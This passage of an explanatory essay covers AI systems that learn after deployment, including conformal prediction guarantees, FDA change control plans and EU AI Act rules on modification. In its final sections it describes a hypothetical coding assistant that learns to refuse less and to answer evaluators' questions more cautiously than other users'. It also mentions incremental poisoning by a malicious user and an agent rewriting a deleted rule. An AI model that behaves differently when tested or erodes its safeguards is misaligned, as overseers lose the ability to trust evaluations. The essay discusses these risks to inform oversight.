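Choosing the step size involves the same compromise as it does for a mail filter. Raising the step from 0.005 to 0.05 shrinks the bound after 10,000 predictions from 0.018 to 0.0019, but then three misses in a row, rather than 23, are enough to make the next range infinite. Gibbs and Candès's analysis suggests that the step should grow with the square root of the speed of change, so it should double if the world shifts four times as fast.

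### Misses that the average hides

Suppose every tenth refund is for a business, and the ranges always contain the true time for private customers but never for businesses. The miss rate is then exactly 10%. The nine hits raise the setting by a total of 0.0045 and the miss lowers it by the same amount, so the method never corrects the ranges for businesses.

The guarantee also has little bearing on any single refund or short run of refunds. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the ordinary one because it promises coverage only on average over the whole stream. The first 23 refunds could all be misses, which would lower the setting to −0.0035 and make the next seven ranges include every possible time. Those ranges would be certain hits but useless to a customer who wants to know how long to wait. A forecaster could even meet the 90% target without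 looking at any data, by repeatedly giving nine infinite ranges and then an empty one.

Even if a predicted range is correct, the action based on it may be bad. A police force could predict a range for the number of crimes it will record in each district and be right nine times in ten, while a feedback loop gradually moved its patrols into one district.

The method also requires feedback on whether each prediction was a hit. If the company learns of misses only through complaints and counts silence as a hit, the setting rises by 0.0005 with every customer who doesn't complain. After 1,800 such customers, the range has shrunk to nothing.

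A more useful promise would state where a system will fail as well as how often. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that this is more practical than proving that a system works everywhere. In its example, six self-driving systems all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails mostly on winding roads, so a simple formula can predict its likely failures before passengers set off. Another fails in a pattern that is hard to explain by bends or fog. But such a formula describes the system only as it was when the formula was fitted, so a system that keeps learning would need a new one from time to time.

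### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces this problem with medical devices that contain AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Manufacturers generally have to file again when they change it. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. After the agency reviews both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

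The latest guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and follows a final version from December 2024. It recommends that a plan have three parts. For software that looks for tumours in lung scans, they might read like this:

1. What will change: the manufacturer will retrain the model on images from new types of scanner.
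2. How it will develop and test the change: the new version must find at least 90% of tumours in 1,000 scans that it never trained on, with no more false alarms than before.
3. What the effects may be: accuracy on older scanners could fall, so the manufacturer will test those separately.

A plan can't authorise open-ended learning from whatever data the system receives in use. The law firm King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes a parallel FDA draft for all devices, under which a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". Any other change remains subject to the usual rules on new submissions. For example, the plan above would not cover adding pneumonia detection to the lung software.

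*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a system that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The developers put each patient's data in either the training set or the test set, never both. They also checked that the update did not do worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

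The two checks protect against slow decline to different degrees. The overall targets stay fixed, so they can't loosen over ten updates. A subgroup check that compares each version only with the one before could miss a gradual decline, as with the edit rate of Cursor's Composer.

Accuracy tests would also miss some feedback loops. The hypothetical intensive-care model would pass an accuracy test after every update, because the hospital makes the model's predictions of death come true by withholding treatment.

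Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, and 15 of the 28 were for radiology. Dabek and colleagues looked at 2023 to 2025 in a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, they found that most manufacturers of AI devices did not use plans, and called this a "missed opportunity". The counts don't show why, though a manufacturer that doesn't intend to update its device doesn't need a plan.

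Outsiders would also struggle to check how an update affects different groups of patients. Of the 168 public summaries from 2024, only 73 gave any data on patients' sex and only 26 on their race or ethnicity.

### European rules for systems that learn after sale

The EU's AI Act has a clause on "high-risk" systems that continue to learn once they are on the market. High-risk systems include many medical devices and software that screens job applicants. *Article 15* of the Act requires developers to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that possibly biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and to take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. The article requires consistent accuracy throughout a system's life but sets no figure. Developers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

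The word "biased" may narrow the clause. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops more broadly, as any case where a model's outputs influence the distribution of its data. An accurate score can also influence its data, as Scotland's hospital-admission score may have done, and a court might not call such a score biased.

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems need a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements, and a new one after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines what counts as substantial. CERRE, a think tank, published it in a series that received support or input from the think tank's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. A change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's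 purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider specified them in advance and documented them. CERRE adds that these changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video interviews, the modification is probably substantial, and the retailer would take on the legal duties of a provider. It is less clear whether the modification is substantial if the retailer only retrains the software periodically on the past year's applications, although this could change how accurate it is for different demographic groups. If the application data include who got the job, the software would also be learning from its own earlier rankings.

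The outcome depends heavily on how broadly the provider defined the first assessment. A provider that lists many possible changes has more to assess at the start and less to reassess later. CERRE calls this a strategic choice.

Several systems can also drift together without any of them needing a new assessment. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and a second to raise the alarm if the patient gets worse afterwards. The second system uses tighter alarm limits for patients the first rates as high-risk. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly people. The update might move some patients to a lower risk class, so the second system would apply looser limits to them. It may then perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

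These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The regulation doesn't specify whether a year of learning from users counts as a design change. According to CERRE, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

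The same regulation lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. For systems outside the high-risk category, it specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. It permits these bias checks but doesn't require them.

### When the tested version is gone

American and European rules both compare a changed system with the version that was assessed, which is difficult if the system never stops changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting software flaws. These findings remain valid until the next version if CodeBot's weights stay fixed, but if it updates them whenever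 users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, the findings describe a version no longer in use.

CodeBot could become more dangerous without any attack. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for good reasons, and it learns how to exploit those vulnerabilities. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate purpose. If CodeBot learns from their satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less, including when the purpose isn't legitimate. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and answer those more cautiously than other questions.

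The Oxford piece argues that this kind of learning is still some way off for the most advanced models, because companies train, test and release them in separate steps. Cursor still follows those steps, running tests before each new release. But its cycle takes about five hours, which seems too short for outside experts to check whether each version would, for example, help someone make biological weapons.

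Learning during use can also undo safeguards that depend on what a system doesn't know. Some developers leave dangerous material out of a model's initial training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an agent could pick up the same material later, while working. A company that offers fine-tuning can screen a customer's whole dataset, but a malicious user could teach an agent one harmless-looking example at a time.

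### The price of each safeguard

Freezing the weights keeps a test valid the longest, but the system falls behind. CodeBot wouldn't know about software libraries released after its training, and it would repeat the same mistake no matter how often a user corrected it. Freezing also doesn't protect against a changing world, as in 2008, when the method with the fixed setting was the one that failed on Fannie Mae.

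A developer could instead let the system learn within limits, and retest it if it moves too far from the version that evaluators examined. It is better to measure that distance by behaviour than by weights, because a network's weights can rotate a long way without changing its answers, while a small change in one shared weight can alter many of them. For example, the limit might be that the refusal rate on a fixed set of probes stays within 2 percentage points of the original. But such a limit covers only what the probes test, and it will sometimes block useful learning.

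The Oxford piece also suggests looking inside the model. If researchers knew the 50 or so internal features that produce refusals, they could check those features after every update and perhaps catch a change before it showed in the model's answers. The piece acknowledges that existing methods assume the model doesn't change. Because of representational drift, checking the same features could raise a false alarm when the model still refuses as it should.

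Retesting every version is simple but takes many requests. To be 95% confident that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than one in 1,000 requests of some type, a developer must test about 3,000 randomly chosen requests and find no harmful answers. With a release every five hours, the developer would have to check about 100,000 answers a week for each type of request. A test that wrongly rejects 5% of sound versions would also block one or two good releases each week.

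Agents with long memories are even harder to test, because their behaviour depends on what they remember. Developers can invent a memory of the right size, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that imitating months of events that led to one another is much harder. Developers could avoid this problem by regularly testing copies of the agent while it is in use, but that would take considerable computing and staff time.

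If a test finds a problem, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, provided it has kept one. Suppose it has saved 100 versions since the last one it knows was sound. It can find the first faulty version in about seven tests by testing the middle one, narrowing the search to the half where the fault began, and repeating. This works only if the fault persists in every later version once it appears.

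Going back to an earlier version also discards everything useful the system has learned since, and it can't help users who have already acted on bad advice. The conversations from the faulty period remain, and training on them could bring the fault back, just as an agent can rewrite a deleted rule from its old records. The Oxford piece proposes that the law require detailed logs of what a system learned in use. With such logs, a company could leave those conversations out of later training, but it would have to keep an extensive record of what its users said and did.
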